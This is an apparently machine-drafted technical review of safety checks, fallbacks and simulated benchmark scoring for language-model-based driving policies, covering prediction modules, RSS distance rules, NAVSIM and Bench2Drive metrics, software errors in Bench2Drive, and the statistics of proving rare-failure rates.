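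Such models are fast but can choose badly when they must anticipate another player's move. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, Jev, in simple two-player games. In games where the most tempting move was wrong, Jev chose correctly only 33% of the time when it had to anticipate its opponent, but 98% of the time when the input stated the opponent's move. When asked separately, it predicted that move correctly in 90% of cases, so it apparently struggled to predict and choose in a single pass. Small typed models also do badly in long tasks. In *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four of them succeeded in at most 3.1% of closed-loop tasks, which ranged from web shopping to driving, while the best open language model reached 32.9%.

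Jev-AD therefore uses another model for prediction. Every half second, a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and a rank-16 adapter receives the recent positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as text. For each of five meta-actions, it predicts the acceleration and steering of up to nine vehicles over the next 2 seconds. Ordinary code turns these predictions into paths, checks them for collisions, and labels an action "DANGER" if the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. Jev then receives a short statement of each outcome, along with the passenger's request, and chooses one action. The decision takes about 0.25 seconds in total.

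Qu and colleagues tested the system in a simulated motorway merge and on replayed recordings of two congested American freeways, with 500 drives in each. The replayed cars followed their recorded paths until they had to react to the ego vehicle. The table shows the share of drives that ended in a collision.

| Decision model and information | Simulated merge | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, scene description only | 26.0% | 48.2% |
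| Jev, constant-velocity predictions | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Jev, learned predictions (Jev-AD) | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Jev, predictions from a copy of the simulator | 2.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, learned predictions | 2.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna, learned predictions | 0.6% | – |

### Where the drop in collisions came from

Constant-velocity prediction assumes that every other vehicle keeps its current speed and heading, and it takes a few lines of code. It prevented nearly as many collisions in the merge as the trained predictor did, so the trained predictor was not the main reason for the drop in collisions. On replayed traffic, constant-velocity prediction did slightly better, with 9 collisions against 14, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from stating the consequences, however they were predicted.

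The trained predictor did improve other parts of the driving. Constant-velocity prediction assumes that the car behind will not brake, so it often predicted a rear-end collision when a passenger asked to stop. With constant-velocity prediction, the car stopped for only 90 of 100 simulated requests and took 3.4 seconds to stop on replayed traffic. With the trained predictor, it stopped for all 100 and took 1.8 seconds on replayed traffic.

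Jev itself may not have contributed much to safety either, since two other language models also had few collisions when they received the same predictions. None of the tested versions replaced Jev with a fixed rule that picks the safe action closest to the passenger's request, which would be a useful comparison. The most likely explanation is that prediction and simple arithmetic prevented most of the collisions, and that Jev's main contribution was to understand requests such as "I get carsick easily".

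The rule against dangerous actions was an instruction in Jev's input, not a hard filter. Jev followed it in 98.7% of the merge decisions in which a safe option existed. If violations were independent, a drive with 20 such decisions would have a 23% chance of at least one violation. Most violations did no harm, because an action labelled dangerous does not always lead to a crash. Only one of Jev-AD's 12 collisions in the merge came after Jev violated the instruction, so a hard filter would have changed that one.

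Eight of the other collisions involved a car trapped near the end of the slip road, where every option had looked dangerous for several decisions. By then, a filter has no safe option to choose. The car needed to avoid the situation earlier, but predicting only 2 seconds ahead didn't allow that. SanDRA's requirement that a safe stopping plan always exist addresses this problem more directly.

### Safety envelopes

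A simpler kind of check leaves out the simulation of each action and enforces minimum distances. The best-known example is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Mobileye researchers proposed in 2017. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* lists its five rules, which cover safe distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding crashes. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

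*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_f)

Here *v* is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time, *a* its maximum acceleration before it reacts and *b* the braking it can guarantee. The vehicle in front has speed *v*_f and can brake at up to *b*_f. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. With both vehicles at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *b*_f = 8 m/s², the car must stay at least 22 m behind. If it comes closer, it has to brake, whatever the language model proposes.

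The formula takes almost no computing time and anyone can check it, but its result depends on the constants. If the vehicle in front could brake at 10 m/s², the required distance would be 27 m. RSS is designed to prevent crashes that the car itself would cause, so a car that obeys it can still be hit by someone else. Reachability analysis takes longer to compute but accounts for the shape of the road and for each proposed manoeuvre.

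Another method, the control barrier function, limits how quickly a safety margin may shrink. If *h* is the distance to the vehicle ahead minus the required gap, the controller must keep *h*ₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ)*h*ₖ, with γ between 0 and 1. A margin that starts positive therefore never becomes negative. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) put a planner with this constraint below a language model of 135 million parameters that chose lane changes in highway-env. Although the paper's title includes the phrase "safety guarantees", the success rate fell from 100% in light traffic to 98% in medium and 84% in dense traffic.

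The guarantee is soft because the planner may break the constraint, although plans that do so are penalized. Shu and colleagues allowed this because a strict constraint can leave the planner with no solution. When they restricted such violations in a second set of tests, the success rate fell in all three settings, in one case from 97.5% to 90%. A strict constraint is therefore useful only if the car has a safe fallback for when no plan satisfies it.

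### Braking, stopping and calling for help

Braking is the usual fallback, but it is not always safe. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that brakes when no trajectory passes its check, and notes that this braking lacks the assurance of a checked plan. Stopping can also create a hazard. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars because the traffic lights were out, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

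A person behind the wheel can take over only if they are paying attention and have time to react. A remote assistant has even less time, because the question, the video and the answer all have to cross a network. Remote help therefore suits a car that has stopped safely but cannot determine how to proceed.

The human fallback can also be wrong. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The automated system had stopped correctly, and the remote assistant introduced the error.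 Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November US regulators opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations.

### Objections to safety checks

One objection is that a cautious enough check makes any policy look safe, since a parked car causes few collisions. With traffic rules added, SanDRA spent about a quarter of its time under the fail-safe plan and covered 16% to 25% less distance in the version that allows for all motions. Lin and colleagues say that most simulated scenes began with the car already too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake first. Without the traffic rules, the same version covered nearly as much distance as DiLu in the lightest traffic. These points partly answer the objection, but in dense real traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap the car had just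 opened. Lin and colleagues also count fail-safe braking as justified by definition, so it never violates their rule against unnecessary braking, even if it surprises the driver behind.

Checks also depend on perception. In the earlier merge example, if the sensors missed vehicle B, both reachability analysis and RSS would approve a lane change in front of it. SanDRA and Jev-AD were both given exact positions in their tests, so the results don't cover this kind of failure. Developers can give the check its own sensors and software, or have it treat hidden areas as if they might contain a vehicle. Independent sensors help most when they fail for different reasons, as a camera and a radar often do in fog.

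Checks on distance and speed also miss some things that matter, so they cannot replace good judgement in the policy. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that the standard checks are not designed to catch a misunderstood direction or an invented object. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A geometric check would approve driving past, whereas a vision-language model might suggest another route.

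Finally, the checker itself can contain errors. Engineers may write a traffic rule incorrectly, choose the wrong braking constants or introduce a software bug. The RSS distance formula is small and fixed, so engineers can examine it much more thoroughly than a neural network, but this is not true of every check. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies shields, which list the permitted actions for every situation and work with any learned policy. Software generates these lists, and they typically cover thousands of states, so people struggle to see why a shield blocks a particular action. Learned checkers are even harder to verify. Jev-AD's predictor missed about 5% of dangerous actions in simulation and 7% on replayed traffic.

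### Whose result it is

A collision rate measured with a safety check in place reflects the combined performance of the policy, the predictor, the checker and the fallback. In SanDRA's tests, GPT-4o's share of collision-free runs in the hardest setting rose from 73% to 100% when only the prediction method changed. The 100% figure should not be credited to GPT-4o alone or expected from GPT-4o with a different checker.

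Testing the policy and the checker separately can also miss how they interact. Suppose policy A proposes a dangerous action once in 100 decisions and the checker misses 5% of these, so one dangerous action gets through in every 2,000 decisions. Policy B proposes dangerous actions half as often, but most of them come from objects that the sensors missed, so the checker misses 40%. One dangerous action then gets through in every 500 decisions, four times the rate for policy A, even though policy B is safer when tested alone.

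A check can also hide bad driving that does not end in a crash. GPT-4o-mini, with Jev-AD's predictions, collided in 2.2% of drives, slightly less often than Jev. But it mostly did not respond when passengers asked it to stop, averaging 20 m/s after such requests, compared with 4 m/s for Jev. Test reports should therefore include results with the check switched off. If developers retrain the policy or change the check, they need to test the two together again.

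## How simulated driving tests score a policy

A policy's score depends heavily on the test. EvaDrive, a planner without a language model, scores 94.9 out of 100 on NAVSIM but only 65 on Bench2Drive, according to figures that Yang and colleagues collected. The table lists five common tests, from least to most interactive.

| Test | What the policy receives after its first plan | Other traffic | Main score |
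|---|---|---|---|
| Distance error on nuScenes | The next recorded images, whatever it planned | Recorded | Metres from the human's path |
| NAVSIM | Nothing, because it plans only once | Recorded | 0 to 100 |
| Pseudo-simulation (NAVSIM v2) | Prepared images from places near the end of the plan | Vehicles react | 0 to 100 |
| highway-env | Exact positions, updated after each action | Vehicles react | Collisions, speed or reward |
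| Bench2Drive | Simulated sensor data, updated after each action | Vehicles react | 0 to 100 |

### Distance from the recorded trajectory

The oldest of these measures is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions:

error = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*ŷ*ₜ − *y*ₜ‖

Here *ŷ*ₜ is where the plan puts the car at time *t*, *y*ₜ is where the human driver was, and *T* is the number of points, typically six over 3 seconds. If the human drove past a row of parked cars at 10 m/s, a plan that follows the same line at 9 m/s has an average error of 1.75 m. A plan that matches the human's speed but passes 0.5 m closer to the cars has an average error of only 0.5 m, even if it scrapes a door mirror.

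Many nuScenes scenes are also easy. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) points out that straight driving is overrepresented and that papers compute the errors inconsistently. Earlier researchers had found that a small network could match the best planners on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

### NAVSIM's four-second score

In NAVSIM, the policy makes one plan from recorded images. Software then moves a simulated car along the plan for 4 seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score, called PDMS, is

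PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, ½ if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it does not.
- TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if the ride is comfortable, which means that acceleration and its rate of change stay within limits.
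- EP (ego progress) runs from 0 to 1. It compares the distance covered along the route with what a rule-based planner with perfect information would achieve.

A plan that passes every check and has a progress value of 0.8 scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.917, or 91.7 out of 100. If the same plan gets too close to the vehicle ahead, the time-to-collision (TTC) value becomes 0 and the score drops to 50. If the car leaves the drivable area, the score is 0, the same as for hitting a pedestrian.

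The recorded human drivers scored only 94.8, according to *TerraTransfer++* (2026). They caused no collisions and stayed on the road, but they scored 87.5% on progress, which accounts for nearly all of the lost points. A planner can therefore outscore them by driving faster.

NAVSIM v2 introduced an extended score, EPDMS. It adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplied terms, and lane keeping and another comfort check to the weighted average. It also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one, for example by crossing into the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe.

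### Pseudo-simulation with a perturbed second stage

A single plan cannot show whether a policy recovers from its own errors. Cao and colleagues designed pseudo-simulation to test this without running a full simulator:

1. The policy plans from a recorded moment, and software carries out the plan for 4 seconds. Other vehicles react to the ego vehicle by following a simple driver model. The plan receives a score *s*.
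2. The developers have already rendered images from about a dozen positions around the place the human driver reached after 4 seconds. The positions lie up to 2 m to either side and 5 m apart along the road.
3. The policy makes a new four-second plan from each position *i*, which receives a score *r*ᵢ.
4. Software averages these new scores, giving the most weight to positions close to where the original plan ended, and multiplies the average by *s*.

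In symbols,

total = *s* × Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ²/(2σ²))

where *d*ᵢ is the distance from position *i* to the end of the original plan and σ² is 0.1 m². Suppose the original plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.1 m from one position and 0.4 m from another. Their weights are 0.95 and 0.45. If the policy scores 0.9 from the nearer position and 0.4 from the farther one, the weighted average is 0.74 and the total is 0.67. A position 5 m away has practically no influence.

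The positions are sparse along the road, so a plan can end 2.5 m from the nearest one and still be scored from that position. *CodeWAM* (2026) notes that the official program weights all the positions equally if they are so far from the plan's end that their weights round to zero.

Cao and colleagues compared the method with closed-loop simulation for 83 planners. The two-stage score explained about 80% of the variance in closed-loop scores, while a single-stage score explained 70%. The two-stage method needed 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for closed-loop simulation. The planners had no language models and received exact positions instead of images, so the comparison supports the scoring method but does not test the rendered images.

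In a separate check of the images, a camera-based planner without a language model, trained only on real images, scored 62.3 on the recorded images, 61.0 on images rendered from the same positions, and 44.2 on images rendered from the shifted positions. Unfamiliar positions evidently caused most of the drop, as covariate shift would predict.

A planner's initial plans can improve while its recovery gets worse. Extra training raised the first-stage score of the planner in *VITAL* (2026) from 82.3 to 83.3 but lowered its second-stage score from 47.1 to 46.2. These scores come from navhard, the official set of difficult scenes for pseudo-simulation, which has 450 recorded moments and 5,462 rendered ones.

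### highway-env

highway-env, the simulator used for DiLu and SanDRA, is fully closed-loop but does not test perception. Its standard reward has the form

reward = *a*(*v* − *v*_min)/(*v*_max − *v*_min) − *b* × collision

where *v* is the car's speed, the usual range is 20 to 30 m/s, and *a* and *b* are weights that researchers can change.

Highway-env has no standard set of routes or common leaderboard. Researchers choose the number of lanes, the density of traffic and the length of a run. A full run lasted 30 seconds for DiLu, 6 seconds for SanDRA and 40 seconds in *SARAD*. If the risk of a collision stays constant over time, a policy that avoids collisions in 98% of 6-second runs would avoid them in 90% of 30-second runs. Success rates from different highway-env papers are therefore rarely comparable.

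### Bench2Drive's driving score

Bench2Drive runs in CARLA and covers 44 types of scenario, such as blocked lanes and unprotected turns. Each has five routes of roughly 150 m, according to *Expand-and-Prune* (2026), which makes 220 in total. The driving score is

DS = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (RCᵢ × Πⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ)

RCᵢ is the percentage of route *i* that the car completes, and *n* is the number of routes. Each violation *j* multiplies the route's score by a penalty factor *p*ᵢⱼ, which is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that drives half of the route without a violation and then stops for good scores 50.

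The success rate is stricter than the driving score because it counts only routes the car completes without a violation. A policy that hits another vehicle on every tenth route and otherwise drives perfectly has a success rate of 90% but a driving score of 96. The penalty for a collision is the same at walking pace as at 50 km/h.

Older CARLA rules apply a penalty factor of 0.70 for driving too slowly. Bench2Drive reports speed separately, as "efficiency", and allows more time per route. Hydra-NeXt, a planner without a language model, scores 65.9 under the older rules and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's, so a comparison has to use the same rules for every model.

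Neither measure covers whether the car follows spoken or typed instructions. In *Language2Drive*'s CARLA tests, SimLingo had a driving score of 65 but carried out both instructions in only 1% of instruction pairs.

### Which open-loop scores predict closed-loop results

Closed-loop tests can take hours per model, so a quicker test that predicted their results would be useful. In May 2026, Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published open-loop and closed-loop scores in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* They used Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if two measures rank the planners in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

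| Open-loop measure | Planners | ρ with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance error | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM score (PDMS) | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 8 | 0.45 |

Smaller distance errors are better, so a useful error measure would have a ρ close to −1. With seven planners, a ρ of −0.36 is indistinguishable from no relationship (p = 0.43), and calculating ρ from the scores printed in the paper gives −0.14. Distance error therefore did not predict closed-loop results, while the NAVSIM score did.

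None of these planners contains a language model, but Yang and colleagues list three language-based planners with results on both nuScenes and Bench2Drive, and distance error does not predict their driving scores either. VDRive has an error of 0.29 m and a driving score of 66, MindDriver has 0.33 m and 65, and AutoVLA has the largest error, 0.40 m, but the best driving score, 79.

Eight planners are too few for a precise correlation. The NAVSIM score's correlation of 0.90 has a rough 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.98. The interval is 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collision avoidance, so the data do not establish that progress is the better predictor. Much of the difference between those two correlations comes from one planner, SafeDrive, which had the best collision result on NAVSIM but the fifth-best driving score. Without it, the correlation for collision avoidance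 rises from 0.45 to 0.67.

SafeDrive scored lower than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its result to caution, which they say led to penalties for slow driving, but the scores they used follow Bench2Drive's own rules, which leave out this penalty. SafeDrive also made more progress than both of them on NAVSIM, so caution does not explain its Bench2Drive result well.

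Yang and colleagues give both scores for three more planners, EvaDrive, DriveDPO and AutoVLA. Adding them also lowers the correlation (ρ) from 0.90 to 0.63, mainly because EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score of the eleven planners but only the seventh-highest driving score. The three planners' developers may have used different versions of a model in the two tests, a problem Wang and colleagues tried to avoid when they selected planners.

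*BridgeSim* runs planners trained on recorded data in a closed-loop simulator and offers an explanation for the gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance. Planners lost some performance because the simulated sensor data looked unfamiliar, but standard adaptation could recover most of that loss. *BridgeSim* attributes the larger part of the gap to training objectives that ignore how traffic reacts to a plan. With such an objective, improving open-loop accuracy or using more computing time on each plan brought little closed-loop benefit and sometimes made the driving worse.

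### What rewarding progress means for safety

The higher correlation for progress does not mean that progress matters more for safety than avoiding collisions. Bench2Drive's driving score partly measures progress itself, because it starts from the share of the route completed. The eight planners also differed too little in collision avoidance for that measure to rank them well, with NAVSIM values between 97.8 and 99.5, compared with 78.7 to 91.3 for progress.

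The weights in a test score, like those in a training reward, determine how much risk a planner can take in exchange for speed. Suppose a planner averages 0.99 on NC and 0.90 on the weighted average of the other terms. If bolder driving raises its progress by 10 percentage points, the weighted average rises to 0.94, and the planner could then cause a collision in about 4 more of every 100 scenes without lowering its NAVSIM score.

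A planner can also raise its score by trading progress for safety. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) changed how a planner without a language model chooses its speed. In navhard's second stage, its collision-avoidance value rose from 79.9 to 90.3 and its progress fell from 89.6 to 78.8. The total score rose from 31.9 to 38.0. Readers need the separate values to tell whether a planner gained points by driving more safely or by driving faster.

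### Errors in Bench2Drive's software

In October 2026, members of the same group reported in *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues) that Bench2Drive's software was distorting some results. They reran eight models and found that the comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

One cause was faulty arithmetic. The software assumed 10 measurements per second when CARLA records 20, which doubled the calculated jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates appear about 57 times too high. As a result, moving cars failed the comfort check almost all the time. The software also scored each second separately, so a stuck car was rated comfortable for every second it stood still. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the arithmetic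 and scored comfort by distance travelled, which cut the correlation to 0.06.

The default controller had a more serious flaw. It is supposed to steer towards the points the model planned, but it often steered towards the next target point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of the frames. This can hide a model's steering errors or cancel a swerve around an obstacle. The researchers switched this behaviour off and ran UniAD and VAD, two planners without language models, on a set of 10 routes. They then also corrected the spacing of the target points, which had differed from the training data.

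| Planner | Driving score, default software | Model does its own steering | Target points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – | – |

The constant-speed baseline drove towards the target points at 5 m/s and ignored its sensors. Its default score was within 5 points of both planners' scores, so on these routes the score hardly distinguished the planners from a program that did not react to traffic.

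Ten routes are a small sample, and the effect looks smaller on the full test of 220 routes. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 on the full test, compared with its usual published score of 45.8, and VAD scored 46.2, compared with 42.4.

The steering flaw affects only models that pass their planned points to the default controller. Of the eight models, only UniAD and VAD did so. The two with language models, ORION and SimLingo, scored 75.3 and 87.7 in the rerun, close to their published 77.7 and 85.1. The flaw therefore does not affect their driving scores, but it could affect other language-based planners that use the default controller.

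The error in the comfort score affects all models. SimLingo had the third-best comfort score of the eight under the original method and the worst under the corrected one, while ORION had the best corrected score. The researchers did not check whether ORION's and SimLingo's target points match their training data. A constant-speed baseline would also be useful for language-based planners, because it shows how much of a score comes from following the route.

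### Current results on Bench2Drive

The two highest scores come from systems with language models, both published in November 2026. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines an existing driving model, AutoMoT, with a 2-billion-parameter VLM and hand-over rules that let conventional programs take control in difficult situations. *DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model with only 135 million parameters to a conventional end-to-end planner. *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026), also from November, presents a model that chooses between driving directly, reasoning in language and predicting how the scene will change, but it scores below the best planners without language models. The table compares them with other published results, apparently all on the older of Bench2Drive's two sets of routes.

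| System | Language model | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE-Drive with AutoMoT | Yes | 97.7 | 92.7% |
| DRIFT, language model on | Yes | 97.0 | 89.4% |
| BridgeDrive | No | 96.3 | 89.3% |
| DRIFT, language model off | Only in training | 96.0 | 86.5% |
| TFv6 | No | 95.2 | 86.8% |
| AgentMoT | Yes | 94.5 | 85.5% |
| LinkVLA | Yes | 91.0 | 74.6% |
| SparseDriveV2 | No | 89.2 | 70.0% |
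| SimLingo | Yes | 85.1 | 67.3% |

PDM-Lite is a rule-based driver with perfect information that supplied training data for several of these systems. It scores 97.0, with a success rate of 92.3%. The best systems have therefore reached the level of a driver they learned from, which leaves little room for higher scores.

ROSE-Drive used coding agents to study recorded drives on the benchmark and revise the conventional programs, then reported results on the same benchmark, so its score there is not a clean test result. On Longest6, another CARLA test that was kept out of this process, AutoMoT scored 25 alone and 52 with the full system. The improvement on these unused routes is good evidence that the system helps. Both scores are low partly because the routes are longer and penalties multiply over a route. Three collisions with vehicles reduce a completed route to 22 points.

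On a new set of 220 routes, version 0.0.4, AgentMoT's score falls from 94.5 to 92.3 and AutoMoT's from 89.7 to 84.3, while SimLingo's rises from 85.1 to 86.6. AutoMoT's larger drop may mean that it suits the older routes especially well, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

Differences in training data make the table hard to interpret. The *DRIFT* paper lists between 234,000 and 3.1 million training frames for the systems it compares. The quality of the demonstrations also matters. TFv6, BridgeDrive and DRIFT learned from an expert that could use only what was visible to the policy's cameras, so it never braked for something outside their view. An earlier published result for BridgeDrive, which AgentMoT's developers quote, was 88.0 instead of 96.3. If the newer data explains that difference, it improved the score more than a language model did for any system in the table.

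DRIFT allows the fairest comparison because the same trained planner can run with or without its language model. It scored 95.97 without the language model, 96.06 with the model running on every frame, and 97.03 with the model running on every second frame. The developers chose the every-second-frame setting using the benchmark itself, so they treat the gain of about one point as only indicative. Much of the gain came from situations such as unprotected left turns, where the score rose from 84.5 to 96.9, but only 15 routes were of this kind.

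Small gaps in the table mean little, because a success rate near 89% over 220 routes has a standard error of about 2 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that driving scores can vary by around 5 points between runs of the same model, although DRIFT's three runs varied much less.

A policy's response time does not affect its score in CARLA, because the simulator can pause until the policy responds. On a Jetson Orin, DRIFT took 35 ms per decision without its language model and 172 ms when the language model ran for every decision.

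### Current results on NAVSIM

On NAVSIM's standard scenes, planners without language models have higher published scores than planners with them. EvaDrive, which has no language model, scores 94.9. The best language-based result among these papers is 91.8, from the 2-billion-parameter planner in *GeoVLDrive* (2026). EvaDrive also scores 0.1 points above the human drivers, but this lead can't come from having fewer collisions, because the human drivers had none.

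Many papers report the extended score on these standard scenes without running the second stage. *GeoVLDrive* reports 90.9, and *OSWAM* (2026) reports 90.3 for both the human drivers and its own planner. Cao and colleagues discourage such unofficial versions of the test because small differences in settings or software can change the score.

Scores on navhard leave more room for improvement. On the March 2026 leaderboard, PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with perfect information, scored 56.6, and DrivoR, a camera-based planner without a language model, scored 54.5. EponaV2, which uses a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, scored 52.0 in Yang and colleagues' July survey.

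Some planners train directly on the NAVSIM score as a reward, which gives them an advantage over planners that only imitate human drivers, so the two groups should be compared separately. Among the imitators, DRIFT scored 87.4 on the standard scenes without its language model and 87.3 with it, and 32.5 without it and 32.8 with it on navhard. The language model made little difference to its planning on NAVSIM. Qwen-Drive-1.0, a larger model with 4 billion parameters and no reward training, scored 87.9 on the standard scenes and 30.5 on navhard, which shows no clear benefit from the larger size.

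## Rare failures and the statistics of finding them

The best success rate on Bench2Drive, 92.7%, corresponds to 16 failed routes out of 220. A policy that completed all 220 could still be far more dangerous than a human driver, because serious failures on real roads are rare and a few hundred test runs can easily contain none.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a policy fails on a randomly chosen route with probability *p*. If the routes are independent, it completes *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out every value of *p* that would have made a clean test less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies

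(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a policy completes 220 test routes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.4%, or one failure in every 73 routes. The true rate may be much lower, but the test is too small to establish that. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 routes without a failure. A single failure among the 220 routes would raise the bound from 1.4% to about 2.1%.

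The bound assumes that routes are independent, but Bench2Drive has five routes for each of 44 types of situation. If a policy passes either all five routes of a type or none of them, the five count as one independent test, and the bound is closer to 3/44, or 7%.

Repeating the same routes adds even less information. Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo with their gate three times, using different random seeds. It completed exactly half of the give-way routes each time, and its overall success rate of 76% varied by only about 0.6 percentage points. If every run had been an independent trial with a 76% chance of success, the variation would typically have been 2.9 points. The model probably failed mostly on the same routes each time, so the 660 runs provide much less information than 660 different routes would.

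### The miles needed to match human drivers

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a death and *C* is the confidence level, the required number of miles without a death is

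*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*)

With *C* = 0.95 and *R* = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, this gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. The same formula gives much shorter distances for less serious events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
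| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These distances are minimums. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet ten times as safe would still have about a one-in-four chance of at least one death, which would fail the test.

Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Their significance test implies that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have a roughly even chance of passing.

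The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same during the test, as Lorenzo Strigini points out, quoted in a mailing-list discussion (Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion if crash-free distance is the only evidence. Waymo's driverless fleet has now covered more than 200 million miles, but its software and the area it drives in have changed over that distance. A developer who adds a new adapter and still wants to count earlier miles as evidence has to argue that the adapter did not make the car less safe.

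### From collisions per episode to collisions per hour

Simulated tests often report collisions per episode, which can make a high rate look low. In the merge test of Jev-AD, the system with predicted outcomes, 12 of 500 episodes ended in a collision, or 2.4%. An episode lasted at most 10 seconds, so the whole test covered at most 5,000 seconds, or 1.39 hours:

12 collisions / 1.39 hours = 8.6 collisions per hour

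That is nearly nine an hour. For comparison, 190 crashes per 100 million miles is one crash in about 17,500 hours at 30 mph.

The figure of nine collisions an hour comes from episodes that all started just before a merge, with other vehicles close by. A real car spends most of its time in easier situations, so the figure does not estimate its collision rate on the road. If a car met two such merges an hour and never crashed elsewhere, a 2.4% risk per merge would mean one collision in about 21 hours. That would still be a terrible record, but the rate is 180 times lower than nine an hour. Converting the test result to a road rate requires knowing how often a car meets each kind of situation.

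The 500 episodes were also not independent. Qu and colleagues used 50 starting scenes, gave five commands in each and counted two cars each time. Nine of the 12 collisions came from three scenes. The collision rate was 0.7% on the first 30 scenes and 5% on the other 20, so stopping after 30 scenes would have made the system look much safer.

Treating all 500 episodes as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 4.2% for the collision rate. Qu and colleagues instead repeatedly sampled whole scenes at random, with replacement, and calculated the collision rate for each set of scenes. This gave a wider interval, 0.6% to 4.8%.

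Resampling does not work when there are no failures, because every resample then has a failure rate of zero. In the replayed traffic, the version with perfect predictions had no collisions in 500 episodes. Qu and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.7% on its collision rate, which assumes that the episodes are independent. But the episodes came from 100 scenes, with five from each. If the episodes from a scene tended to end the same way, the upper limit would be closer to 3/100, or 3%.

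### Searching for likely failures

Ordinary testing wastes most of its runs on uneventful driving. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a search algorithm to find the most likely series of events that leads to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes the general method and demonstrates it on a system that prevents collisions between aircraft.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car without a language model. The car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each step, the search algorithm chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how large the car's sensor errors are, and it receives a reward:

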